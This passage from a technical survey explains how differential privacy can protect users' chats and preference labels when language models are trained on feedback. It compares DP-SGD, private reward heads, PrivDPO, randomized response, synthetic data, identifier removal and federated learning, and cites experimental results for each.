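Memory was the harder limit. Developers usually split a large model's weights, gradients and optimizer data across many GPUs, so no single GPU holds one record's complete gradient. Clipping requires the length of that gradient, and Jiang and colleagues say the usual frameworks can't supply it, so they had to keep a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer data on each GPU. For the 3-billion-weight model, this took more than 80 GB. At four bytes per number, the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that AdamW keeps already come to about 48 GB. Larger models didn't fit on their 96 GB GPUs.

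Better software could reduce this overhead, and some developers can already manage it. Jiang and colleagues cite VaultGemma, a model with about a billion weights that Google pre-trained with differential privacy. But noise also makes more passes over the data worthwhile. Wu and colleagues trained their private reward model for 50 passes and the ordinary one for one.

### Privacy only in the reward model

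Cho and Sun avoid most of these difficulties by training very little. They freeze Gemma-2B-IT, a Google model with about two billion weights, and use the 2,048 numbers in its final layer as a summary h(x, y) of a prompt and response. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

DP-SGD trains only w and b, which total 2,049 numbers, so one record's gradient takes about eight kilobytes, compared with 12 GB for a model with three billion weights. A single GPU was enough for the experiment.

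This choice also limits the size of the gradients. For a reward head, the gradient of one record is the difference between its two summaries, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻), multiplied by a number whose size is between 0 and 1. If no summary is longer than L, no gradient can be longer than 2L, so a developer who sets C to 2L never has to clip. In DPO, the gradient contains the change in a response's probability divided by that probability. This ratio can be very large for an unlikely response, so gradients often have to be clipped. Clipping can push training persistently in the wrong direction, whereas noise tends to average out over many steps. However, Cho and Sun used a clipping limit of 1 in their language-model test, so some clipping may have occurred there too.

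The reference model writes N candidate answers, the private reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This re-ranking is post-processing, so it uses no further privacy budget. It also lets the reward model learn from the full dataset, whereas a pipeline with separate private stages has to split either the data or the budget between them.

In one test dialogue, a user asks for the phone number of a company's founder. The system picked an invented number when it had two or four candidate answers, and a refusal when it had eight or more. Re-ranking can only select from answers the reference model generates, so the private reward model could pick a refusal only when one was among the candidates. A company that uses 16 candidates also has to generate 16 answers to every message. It could instead use the private reward model for reinforcement learning on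 public prompts, but Cho and Sun didn't test this on a language model.

The training set had 32,000 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset, and the test set had 8,000. The two comparison methods trained 102,400 adapter weights privately, one with DPO and the other with a private reward model followed by a simplified form of PPO.

| Method | What counts as correct | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
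| Private reward head | Higher reward for the preferred reply | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | Higher probability of the preferred reply | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private PPO | Higher probability of the preferred reply | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The lead of six to eight points is less reliable than it looks, because the methods are scored differently. A reply's total probability shrinks with every extra word, so a language model tends to score short replies higher regardless of which ones people prefer. This measure also ignores the probability the reference model gave each reply, although DPO trains a model by changing its probabilities relative to the reference model's. A model could therefore learn a good deal from the preferences and still score near 50%. Cho and Sun acknowledge that the scores are specific to each method. They give no score for Gemma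 before training, which would show whether it learned anything from private DPO, and they didn't have people or another model judge the re-ranked answers.

In the top row, quadrupling ε raised accuracy by less than a point, about as much as it varied between runs. Cho and Sun conclude that the frozen summaries, not the noise, limited accuracy. A non-private run of the same reward head would have tested this directly.

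Simulations allowed a fairer comparison because the researchers knew the true rewards and could score every method in the same way. With seven features, 1,000 records, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model, private DPO produced a policy worse than the reference model in all 30 runs. The method with a private reward model and private PPO did so in 47% of runs, and the researchers' method in 7%. But with a weak penalty and only 100 records, their method did worse than private DPO, falling below the reference model in 80% of runs compared with 30%.

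### What the bound means

Cho and Sun also prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. For a fixed penalty β, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where d is the number of features in the reward head and n the number of preference records. The first term is there even without privacy, and the second is the price of privacy.

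Both terms come from squared errors, because near the best policy the shortfall grows with the square of the error in the reward weights. With n records, the sampling error in one weight is about 1/√n. Its square is 1/n, and d weights give the first term, d/n. One record can change an average over n records by an amount proportional to 1/n, so noise of about 1/(nε) is enough to hide that record's effect. The square of this noise is 1/(n²ε²), and d weights give the second term.

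Dividing the second term by the first gives 1/(nε²), so the two are equal when n = 1/ε². With more records than that, the privacy term is smaller. In Cho and Sun's experiment, where d is 2,048 and n is 32,000, the first term is 0.064. The constant b cancels because it is the same for both answers.

| Budget per record | Privacy term | Compared with 0.064 | Records at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
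| ε = 1 | 0.000002 | 1/32,000 | 1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1/320 | 100 |
| ε = 0.02 | 0.005 | 1/13 | 2,500 |
| ε = 0.005 | 0.08 | 1.25 times | 40,000 |

Under the simple rule, a budget of ε = 0.02 per record would give Dana's 50 records a combined ε of 1. According to the formula, even that strict protection would raise the limit on the shortfall by only about 8%.

Cho and Sun also prove a lower limit that no private method can beat. For ordinary privacy budgets and large datasets, both limits shrink in proportion to d/n, so in principle a private method can learn a linear reward about as fast as a non-private one.

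### Why the theory and the full-model experiments disagree

The formula suggests that privacy barely hinders learning at ε = 1, yet Jiang and colleagues lost most of the benefit of DPO at ε = 16. Part of the explanation is that the formula leaves out two large factors. The proof multiplies the privacy term by ln²(n/δ) · ln(1/δ), which is about 5,500 for this experiment and raises the term at ε = 1 from 0.000002 to 0.011. The other factor depends on how evenly the summaries vary across their 2,048 dimensions, and it is at least 8 × 2,048, or about 16,000. With both included, the privacy term is at least about 180, which makes the limit too loose to show how much privacy hinders learning.

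The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment either. For 2,048 features and 95% confidence, it requires at least 174,000 records, but Cho and Sun trained on 32,000. Their simulations used at most nine features, which is closer to the conditions of the proof, and the shortfall shrank with more data and larger budgets, as predicted.

The theory also assumes that people's preferences really are a weighted sum of the frozen model's features. Its measure of the shortfall therefore excludes any performance lost by freezing the model, even if the developer froze it for privacy. That loss may be considerable. Ordinary DPO on a full 3-billion-weight model reached 64% on the Anthropic data, while the private reward head stayed below 60%, although the models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison.

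Full-model training also breaks the formula's other assumptions, so the formula can't be directly extended to it. The loss is no longer convex, and the gradients have no fixed limit, so clipping distorts them. With three billion weights and 161,000 records, d/n is about 19,000, which would make preference learning look hopeless even without privacy. Ordinary DPO works anyway, presumably because only a small number of directions matter for the task. But DP-SGD doesn't identify those directions, so it adds noise to all of them.

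Developers would do well to train as few weights privately as the task allows. A private reward head looks practical today at ε = 1, though it can deliver only a modest improvement. Adapters such as LoRA fall between a reward head and full fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues had some success with them at ε = 4, while Cho and Sun's adapters scored barely above chance at ε = 2 or less.

A large chatbot company might do better than any of these researchers because it has far more data. If each record is used only once, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a larger batch reduces the noise in each step without weakening privacy. Reducing the length of the noise on a 3-billion-weight model from 317 to 1 would require increasing the batch from 64 to about 20,000 records. The same 2,500 steps would use about 50 million records, still at ε = 16, and ε = 1 would take more than ten times as many.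 A service with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably collect that much feedback, but each additional record would add to computing costs, and the largest of these experiments used fewer than half a million records.

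## The cost of protecting only the preference, or everything from one user

Much of the noise in whole-record training serves to hide the prompt and the two answers. If only the choice between the answers is secret, developers can protect it with far less harm to learning. With label-level privacy at ε = 1, the 3-billion-weight model that learned almost nothing from whole-record training at ε = 16 learned nearly as well as an unprotected model. This approach assumes that the prompts are public, which is reasonable for paid annotators but not for Dana. A guarantee for a single choice also protects people less as they make more choices.

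### Flipping labels at random

Stanley Warner devised randomized response in 1965 for survey questions that people tend to evade. When applied to a preference label, it keeps the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which equals σ(ε), and otherwise records the opposite one. At ε = 1, it keeps 73% of labels and flips the rest.

Suppose a paid annotator named Marcus compares two answers about abortion law, and his record shows that he preferred B. That entry is 2.7 times as likely if he really preferred B as if he preferred A. An observer who started at even odds can therefore be at most 73% sure of his choice, whatever the company later does with the record. If the flip happens on Marcus's own computer, the company never sees his true choice. Researchers call this the local model of privacy. In the central model, the company holds the true labels and adds noise during training.

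Flipping also distorts what the reward model learns. If people prefer B 69% of the time, the gap between the two reward scores should be 0.8. After flipping at ε = 1, B wins only 59% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model trained on them in the usual way learns a gap of about 0.35. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because flipping pulls the new ones toward an even split too.

Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, remove the bias by changing the loss:

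corrected loss = σ(ε) · (loss for the recorded label) − (1 − σ(ε)) · (loss for the opposite label)

Let T be the loss on the true label and F the loss on the false one. With probability σ(ε), the recorded label is true and the corrected loss is σ(ε)T − (1 − σ(ε))F. Otherwise it is σ(ε)F − (1 − σ(ε))T. On average the F terms cancel, leaving (2σ(ε) − 1)T. This is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, so training on enough labels leads to the right gap of 0.8.

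But the corrected loss on a single record has no lower limit. A model that can fit each record separately could keep reducing the loss by making the reward gaps ever larger. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming a linear reward with weights of limited size.

The correction also can't restore the information lost when labels are flipped. At ε = 1 the constant 2σ(ε) − 1 is 0.46, so each label carries less than half as much signal as before, with about the same random variation. To compensate, a developer needs 1/(2σ(ε) − 1)² times as many labels, at least where people are close to evenly split.

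| Privacy budget per label | Labels left true | Labels needed to match 1,000 unflipped ones |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 52.5% | 401,000 |
| ε = 0.5 | 62.2% | 16,700 |
| ε = 1 | 73.1% | 4,700 |
| ε = 3 | 95.3% | 1,220 |

### When label privacy becomes nearly free

In the local model, these ratios stay the same however large the dataset grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for d features and n labels, no method can push the squared error below the order of

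d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)² n)

Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the error that privacy adds never becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling error. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves a similar result for the policy RLHF produces, with upper and lower bounds that both shrink in proportion to 1/((e^ε − 1)² n).

The central model loses less accuracy because the company adds noise once to the whole training problem instead of to every label. The error due to privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn), while ordinary sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so with enough data the sampling error is larger.

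*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) describes label privacy in this setting as coming "for free" for sufficiently large datasets. Its algorithm calculates the share of comparisons in which one answer beat another, adds noise to that share and estimates the rewards from the noisy shares. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, if 100 people compare the same two answers, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, against a sampling error of 5 points. With 10,000 people, the noise falls to 0.1 points and the sampling error to 0.5. The two are equal at about 450 comparisons.

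Their theorem assumes that people compare each pair in a fixed set more often as the dataset grows. That could happen if a company shows the same prompts to many annotators. In a chatbot's logs, nearly every prompt and pair of answers occurs once, and with a single comparison the noise would be about ten times as large as the whole range from 0% to 100%. Methods that add noise to the reward model's loss don't need repeated pairs, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested theirs only in simulations with at most ten features.

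### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, applies label-level privacy to DPO on full language models. It relies on a simple property of the DPO gradient. Let ψ be the probability that the model in training currently gives to A being the preferred response, and let v be the gradient of log π(B|x) minus the gradient of log π(A|x). If Marcus prefers B, the gradient of the loss is −βψv. If he prefers A and everything else is the same, it is β(1 − ψ)v.

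These two gradients lie on the same line, and the text of the prompt and answers fully determines the direction of that line. Marcus's choice affects only the position along it. DP-SGD would add noise in all three billion directions, but hiding his choice takes randomness in only one. PrivDPO does this in three steps for each record:

1. Compute ψ, which ordinary DPO does anyway.
2. With probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), replace ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1). Otherwise replace it with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).
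3. Multiply the record's loss by the new value divided by the old one, then continue with ordinary training.

When training starts, ψ is 0.5. If Marcus chose B and ε is 1, the new value is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, so the model takes a step toward B or toward A that is about twice the normal size. If he had chosen A, the probabilities would be reversed. Seeing the step could change an observer's odds on his choice by a factor of at most e. The probability-weighted average of the two values is still 0.5, so the randomness mostly cancels out over many records.

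The method only rescales the loss, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each record and works with the usual software for splitting a model across GPUs. Jiang and colleagues measured almost no slowdown and trained models with up to 32 billion weights. They used each record once, and a second pass would double the privacy budget.

They trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives reward accuracy at ε = 1.

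| Model | Randomized response | PrivDPO | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Most of these figures come from a single run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs in preliminary tests. PrivDPO's lead on Pythia could be chance, but its 3.3-point lead on Qwen probably isn't. At ε = 0.5, the lead on the small Qwen model was under a point, but on the 32-billion-weight version PrivDPO reached 65.2%, compared with 55.5% for randomized response. GPT-4.1, as a judge, preferred the small PrivDPO model's responses to the starting model's 74.5% of the time at ε = 0.5. GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO to ordinary DPO 48.7% of the time on Qwen and 40.2% on Pythia.

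The comparison counts less against randomized response than it appears to, because the version tested was trained on flipped labels with the ordinary loss. Applying Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss to DPO and dividing its gradient by 2σ(ε) − 1 gives exactly PrivDPO's update. PrivDPO is therefore randomized response with the bias removed, and the 3.3 points measure how much the correction helps on a large model. Jiang and colleagues didn't include the corrected loss among their baselines.

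The researchers also attacked the trained models by guessing which answer people had preferred. After ordinary DPO on the Anthropic data, the attack improved by 9.8 points more on training records than on test records, which suggests that the model had memorized labels. After PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points. Uncorrected randomized response did about as well, with a difference of 0.17 points.

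Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained models to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion and gender. They likewise found that randomized response usually beat DP-SGD, but accuracy kept improving until ε was close to 10. For a question with four options, randomized response at ε = 1 keeps the true answer only 48% of the time, while at ε = 9 it would change, on average, less than one of the 1,500 training labels. The good results at high ε therefore come from training on almost unaltered data.

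### Whether the prompts are public

All of these methods leave the prompt and the answers unprotected. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by arguing that prompts usually come from a public dataset. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Reddit posts that OpenAI used to train models to write summaries. The posts were public and a model wrote the summaries, so the annotators contributed only their choices. Those choices can still be sensitive. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe investment advisers whose ratings of financial advice could reveal their strategies and appetite for risk. Label-level privacy protects the information that is sensitive for Marcus and these advisers.

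Label-level privacy protects almost nothing for Dana. It hides only which answer she picked, and its definition assumes that the observer already has her message about lithium and both answers. Someone who knows that much about her would learn little more from how much detail she likes. Label-level privacy also doesn't hide that her record was in the training data, because both datasets in the definition contain it.

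PrivDPO could even expose Dana's text more. Developers usually fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before DPO, which would reveal which answers were preferred. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both answers equally, so this stage reveals nothing about the preference. They count this stage as causing no privacy loss, which is correct if the text is public. With Dana's record, the model would train directly on two answers about her medication without any protection, and Pappu and colleagues found far more verbatim memorization with direct fine-tuning than in reward models.

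The assumption also fails for implicit feedback. When Dana types "No, I take ibuprofen too", her feedback itself contains the private information, and flipping a label derived from that sentence would leave the sentence unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting only the preference is not enough when prompts or responses are sensitive, although they cite health care as a reason for their work.

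Medical training data can reverse the assumption that the preference is private and the text is not. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), a reward model learns to score physicians' replies above those of non-experts. The label depends only on who wrote each reply, so it discloses nobody's opinion, and any private information is in the dialogue. The system uses DP-SGD for fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, and its total ε is the sum of the three stages' budgets.

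A company that wants to protect only the preference for harmless prompts, but everything from the user for sensitive ones, can sort prompts much more easily by source than by content. It knows which prompts its staff wrote for annotators and which ones users typed, while software can't reliably sort prompts by content.

### Fifty labels from one person

Protecting each label separately is not enough, even for a paid annotator. If the annotator rates fifty answers about politics, an observer could combine the weak hints each label gives about their views. User-level privacy for labels limits what anyone can learn from all of the annotator's labels together.

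Zhang and colleagues first examine the obvious approach of dividing the privacy budget equally among a person's labels. With a total of ε = 8 and fifty labels, each label gets ε = 0.16, and randomized response reports it correctly only 54% of the time. With a total of ε = 3, that falls to 51.5%.

In the summarization experiment, 1,800 users had fifty labels each. By the same calculation as in the table above, those 90,000 labels at ε = 0.16 are equivalent to about 570 unflipped ones. If the company instead kept one label per person and applied the whole ε = 8 to it, it would have 1,800 labels, nearly all unflipped. It would therefore learn more by discarding 49 of every 50 labels than by dividing the privacy budget among all of them.

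Their own method, AUP-RLHF, adds noise to gradients. It uses the fact that averaging a person's labels smooths out much of the randomness in them. In each training step, the program does the following:

1. Draw a random group of users and average the gradients of each user's labels, so that everyone contributes one vector.
2. Check, with some added noise, whether most of these averages lie close together. If they don't, stop training.
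3. Remove outliers. The program drops a user if fewer than half of the group lie near that user's average and keeps the user if at least two-thirds do. In between, the chance of being kept rises gradually.
4. Average the remaining vectors, add noise in proportion to the distance within which they cluster, and update the model.

Ordinary user-level DP-SGD has to add enough noise to hide a vector of the largest length that clipping allows. If each person's average is close to everyone else's, replacing one person's labels can move the result only a little, so less noise is enough. The distance between typical averages shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of labels per person.

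With n people and d features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors compare as follows:

| Approach | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| Dividing ε among the labels | (d/ε) · √(m/n) |
| AUP-RLHF | d/√(nm) + d√d/(√m · n · ε) |
| Lower limit for any method | d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε) |

As people contribute more labels, the error grows with the divided budget but shrinks with AUP-RLHF. The privacy term is still d times larger than the lower limit, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to one of their assumptions about the data.

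In practice, AUP-RLHF's advantage over ordinary user-level DP-SGD depends on the privacy budget, ε. With fifty labels per person at ε = 8, AUP-RLHF added noise of 0.19 per step, compared with 0.75 for DP-SGD. At ε = 1, both added about 2.4. The noise also grew when the same number of labels came from fewer people.

To test the result, they trained only the last layer of a reward model and used it to train Gemma-2-2B to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of the starting model. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so preference training had made the model worse. AUP-RLHF won 39%. At ε = 8, which is a weak privacy guarantee, it won 63%, more than any other private method.

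Real users could also be harder to protect than those in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues set the number of users and gave each the same number of labels, which suggests that they divided an existing dataset into artificial users, who would resemble one another more than real people do. Their theory also assumes that one reward function describes everyone's preferences. If people differ, their averages lie further apart, and the method must add more noise or remove more people as outliers. It would tend to remove people with unusual needs, such as someone who asks a general chatbot mainly about psychiatric drugs. Removing them would protect their privacy very well, but the model would learn nothing from them.

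Most importantly for Dana, the guarantee covers all of a person's choices but none of the text they typed. Zhang and colleagues keep the assumption that prompts are public and add noise only when training the reward model, so the other stages use the text without protection.

### Whole conversations

A user like Dana needs a guarantee that covers all her prompts, answers and choices together. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that provides this for preference training and tested it on a language model. Jiang and colleagues name user-level privacy as future work, but only for preferences. Qi and colleagues also leave user-level privacy for later, noting that covering a respondent's n labels with randomized response would multiply ε by n.

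The nearest result from 2026, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung), protects whole prompts in a different kind of training. It studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how they score relative to one another. Zhao and colleagues combine the gradients of all the answers to a problem and then clip once, so the limit on a problem's influence doesn't depend on how many answers the model writes. If they clipped each answer's gradient separately, removing one problem could shift the total by up to the clipping limit times the number of answers.

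At ε = 8, a model with 1.5 billion weights kept 85% of the gain from non-private training on one mathematics test and 90% on another. The researchers repeated the private training without the reward signal to rule out other causes, and the model barely changed. Increasing the noise to the level for ε = 1 lowered the score on the first test by at most 1.2 points. The model kept only 45% of the gain on questions about everyday knowledge, where non-private training had improved it more.

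These results show that a model can learn from private prompts with a tolerable loss of performance, but they don't carry over directly to chats. No program can check whether an answer about lithium told Dana what she needed to know. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so fifty prompts from her would again add up to a privacy budget too large to give her much protection. Zhao and colleagues note that a developer could set the limit per user instead, but they didn't test this.

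The same idea should work for preference records. A developer could combine the gradients of everything Dana contributed, clip the total once and train only a small reward head like Cho and Sun's. The noise would then depend on the number of people instead of the number of chats. Dana's fifty records together would have no more influence on training than another user's single record, so the model would learn less from the people who use it most. For a chatbot that answers health questions, these frequent users may be the patients whose feedback is most useful.

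## Training without the raw conversations

The methods described so far train on the private records and add randomness to limit what the model can reveal. A developer could instead train on a substitute for Dana's conversation, such as an invented chat, a scrubbed copy, an update computed on her phone, or a conversation from someone who volunteered. Most of these substitutes still require software to process her original conversation somewhere.

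### Synthetic preference records

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, use private records only to learn what people like. Their method, DPPrefSyn, then applies those tastes to new answers to public prompts. Dana's record would go through five steps:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, converts her message with answer B and her message with answer A. The program subtracts the second list from the first. The difference represents what B had and A lacked, such as detail about blood tests.
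2. A private form of principal component analysis finds the 20 directions in which these differences vary most. This shrinks each record from about a thousand numbers to 20.
3. Private clustering sorts the records into five groups with similar tastes.
4. DP-SGD trains a small reward model for each group, with one weight for each of the 20 numbers.
5. A language model writes five answers to each public prompt. The program draws one of the reward models at random, with better odds for larger groups, and labels the highest-scoring answer preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. It drops the pair if the scores are too close.

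The developer can use the resulting dataset for DPO or RLHF repeatedly without using more of the privacy budget. The guarantee covers Dana's prompt, both answers and her choice, but only for one record at a time. The published algorithm also uses the exact share of private records in each group, which the privacy proof doesn't account for. Adding noise to five counts would close this small gap with little downside.

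Gao and Yang's main result compares a model trained on synthetic records with one trained on real records using DP-SGD, both at ε = 2. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4o chose the first model's answers over the dataset's own preferred answers 56.48% of the time, and the second model's 37.02% of the time. Training on real records without privacy raised the second figure only to 38.72%, so noise accounts for less than two points of a gap of more than 19.

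Much of the rest probably comes from LLaMA-7B-chat, which wrote the new answers. Before DPO, Gao and Yang fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone, which brought the model being trained to 55.21% with synthetic answers and 31.53% with real ones. DPO on the synthetic pairs added only 1.3 points. The private reward models had helped choose the preferred answers, but their precision hardly mattered, because removing the noise used at ε = 0.5 raised the final score by only 2.5 points. Gao and Yang don't report a run that picked among the five answers at random, which would have isolated the reward models' contribution.

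They did isolate the effect of the answer writer on OpenAssistant, a smaller set of dialogues, at ε = 4:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Real prompts and real answers, with DP-SGD | 6.1% |
| Real prompts and LLaMA-7B-chat's answers, with DP-SGD | 9.5% |
| DPPrefSyn on OpenAssistant's prompts | 10.4% |
| DPPrefSyn on a larger set of public prompts | 11.9% |

Better answers account for 3.4 points of the 5.7-point difference between the first and last rows. On the same prompts, DPPrefSyn's remaining lead is 0.9 points, about as much as its results varied between runs.

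The result can even reverse depending on which model writes the answers. A Qwen-3-4B model won 86.5% of comparisons when trained on answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When trained on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 51.7%, less than the 54.9% it reached with private training on real records. Llama-3-8B also did worse with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers than with real records, while Gemma-2-2B did better with either model's answers than with real records. DPPrefSyn is therefore partly a way of training a weak model on a stronger one's answers. A company that already has one of the strongest models would probably gain less.

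Training on synthetic records protected privacy well. Membership inference on the Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.70 after private training on real records and 0.51 after training on synthetic ones. The synthetic version without noise also scored 0.51, so the protection against this attack came from replacing the text.

### Synthetic prompts

Public prompts may not include questions like Dana's. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to imitate private prompts. The researchers were worried about what the model memorizes and also about annotators reading users' prompts, which private training does not prevent.

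Researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with differential privacy on 180,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had it write a million synthetic prompts. These didn't match the real mix of topics very well, so the researchers added a selection step. It sorts the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters, assigns each real prompt to the nearest cluster, adds noise to the counts, and keeps synthetic prompts in proportion to the noisy counts. An average cluster gets 180 real prompts, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 leaves the counts usable. Selection raised the total ε, the bound on privacy loss, only from 5.94 to 5.98.

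GPT-4 then compared models trained on each set of prompts with one trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks.

| Training prompts for a 7-billion-weight model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| FLAN | 50% |
| Real, with private training (ε = 5.94) | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, without selection (ε = 5.94) | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, with selection (ε = 2.91) | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, with selection (ε = 5.98) | 67.8% |
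| Real, without privacy | 68.9% |

This comparison is fairer than the one for DPPrefSyn because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers for every set. Using private synthetic prompts lowered the score by about one point, while the public tasks in FLAN were a poor substitute for real user prompts.

The evidence for preference training is weaker. In one reinforcement learning experiment, synthetic prompts gave nearly the same reward and win-rate curves as real ones, but the experiment used an existing reward model trained on public preference data. It therefore didn't test whether people's choices about invented prompts train a model as well as choices about their own prompts.

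The method also discards Dana's choice, so the company has to pay someone to compare answers to the invented prompt. It works worst for rare questions. If only five people ask about lithium and night shifts, noise of 10 can erase their cluster, which protects those people but leaves the model no better at answering their question.

In later work, the model that writes the synthetic text never processes the private text. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write a conversation, and a separate program measures how closely it resembles the real ones. The program caps each real conversation's influence, adds noise and returns the average similarity as a reward. They tested this on WildChat by training GPT-2 on 2,000 synthetic conversations at ε = 1. GPT-2 then correctly predicted 45.0% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) in real conversations. It reached 47.1% after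 private training on real conversations, and 33.0% when the model that wrote the synthetic conversations had not been trained with the similarity reward. However, this test measures how well GPT-2 predicts text, not how well it learns users' preferences, and software still has to read every private conversation to compute the similarity.

### Removing identifiers

Removing names and numbers from conversations takes far fewer resources than generating new text, and it preserves the user's own question and choice. Surveyed users found sharing slightly less objectionable when companies removed these details. But removal gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and its measured failures are substantial.

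Yu and colleagues examined about 12,000 prompts from a public Chatbot Arena release whose curators had tried to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information. They still found at least a thousand sensitive passages, which a language model flagged and people verified. They also cite a test in which GPT-4 missed some of the personal information in more than 20% of documents, though the documents weren't chats. The disclosures that Mireshghallah and colleagues found in WildChat had also survived an attempt to remove identifiers.

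Even perfect scrubbing leaves the details that identify a person indirectly. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked an open model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

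The country score is probably too high for properly scrubbed text. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, and the software detected place names but didn't remove them. A history in Portuguese also points to Brazil. The other scores hide large errors. The model classified half of the women as men and classified nobody aged 45 or over correctly. Those people risk getting a false profile, which could still affect the ads or advice they see.

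Identifying a person is much harder than guessing their gender. The best evidence on re-identification comes from 1,250 interviews about work, which Anthropic conducted with an AI tool and published in December 2025. The participants had consented, and Anthropic had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model with web search and easily recovered some of the redacted information in the interviews with scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report that their system identified participants with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

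*AgentDoxx* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common this is. A search of all 1,250 interviews led to a named person in 61 cases, plus 11 more on a second attempt, or about 6% in total. These are only candidate matches, because the dataset has no list of real identities to confirm them against.

Scientists and artists are easier to find than most chatbot users because they describe work they have published. Dana has published nothing, so a web search might not find her, but a colleague could still recognize her.

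### Training on the device

In federated learning, the text stays on the user's device. The phone computes how the model should change and sends only that update, and a server combines the updates from many phones. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) say in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* that Google has used federated learning since 2021 to improve text selection on Android.

Updates can still reveal the data they were computed from. With a reward head like Cho and Sun's, Dana's phone would send a scaled copy of the difference between B and A. To limit what the server or the finished model can reveal, the developer still has to add noise, which brings back the drawbacks of private training.

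Federated learning from preferences is mostly a research subject. In *APPA* (2026), the server writes answers and sends them to several groups, each with a small model that predicts its members' preferences. The groups return only scores, which the server combines and trains on. The server never receives anyone's preference records, but that alone does not formally guarantee privacy. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) notes that each device holds few records and that existing methods fit one reward model for everyone, even though people's tastes differ.

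Federated training also does little for users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those models run on company servers, so Dana's message has left her device before she sees an answer. Federated training makes more sense for assistants that run on the phone.

### Aggregate statistics

A company can also learn from conversations without training on them. If it finds that many people ask about drug side effects, it can hire pharmacists to write and compare answers. Several companies have systems for learning this way, but only some of these systems come with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

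| System | What leaves the device or the log | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's device analytics | A noisy signal from each phone | Formal; Apple gives no ε |
| Google's Pixel Recorder | Encrypted transcripts leave the phone, and noisy topic counts leave the secure hardware | Formal; ε = 1 per user in a published example |
| Google's Urania, run on Gemini chats | Noisy counts, and summaries written from common keywords | Formal; total ε of at most 0.04 |
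| Anthropic's Clio | Summaries of groups of similar chats | Procedural |

Apple queries phones about whether a certain phrase has appeared in requests for custom emoji. Some phones answer at random, and Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a phrase only if hundreds of people use it. For email features, Apple writes synthetic messages and sends their embeddings to phones. Each phone reports, again with noise, which embedding is closest to a few recent emails. Apple can then use the synthetic messages chosen most often to generate training data. Yu and colleagues use a similar selection step, but in Apple's version the real messages never reach the company. Apple collects these trends only from people who opt in to analytics, according to its privacy page of September 2026.

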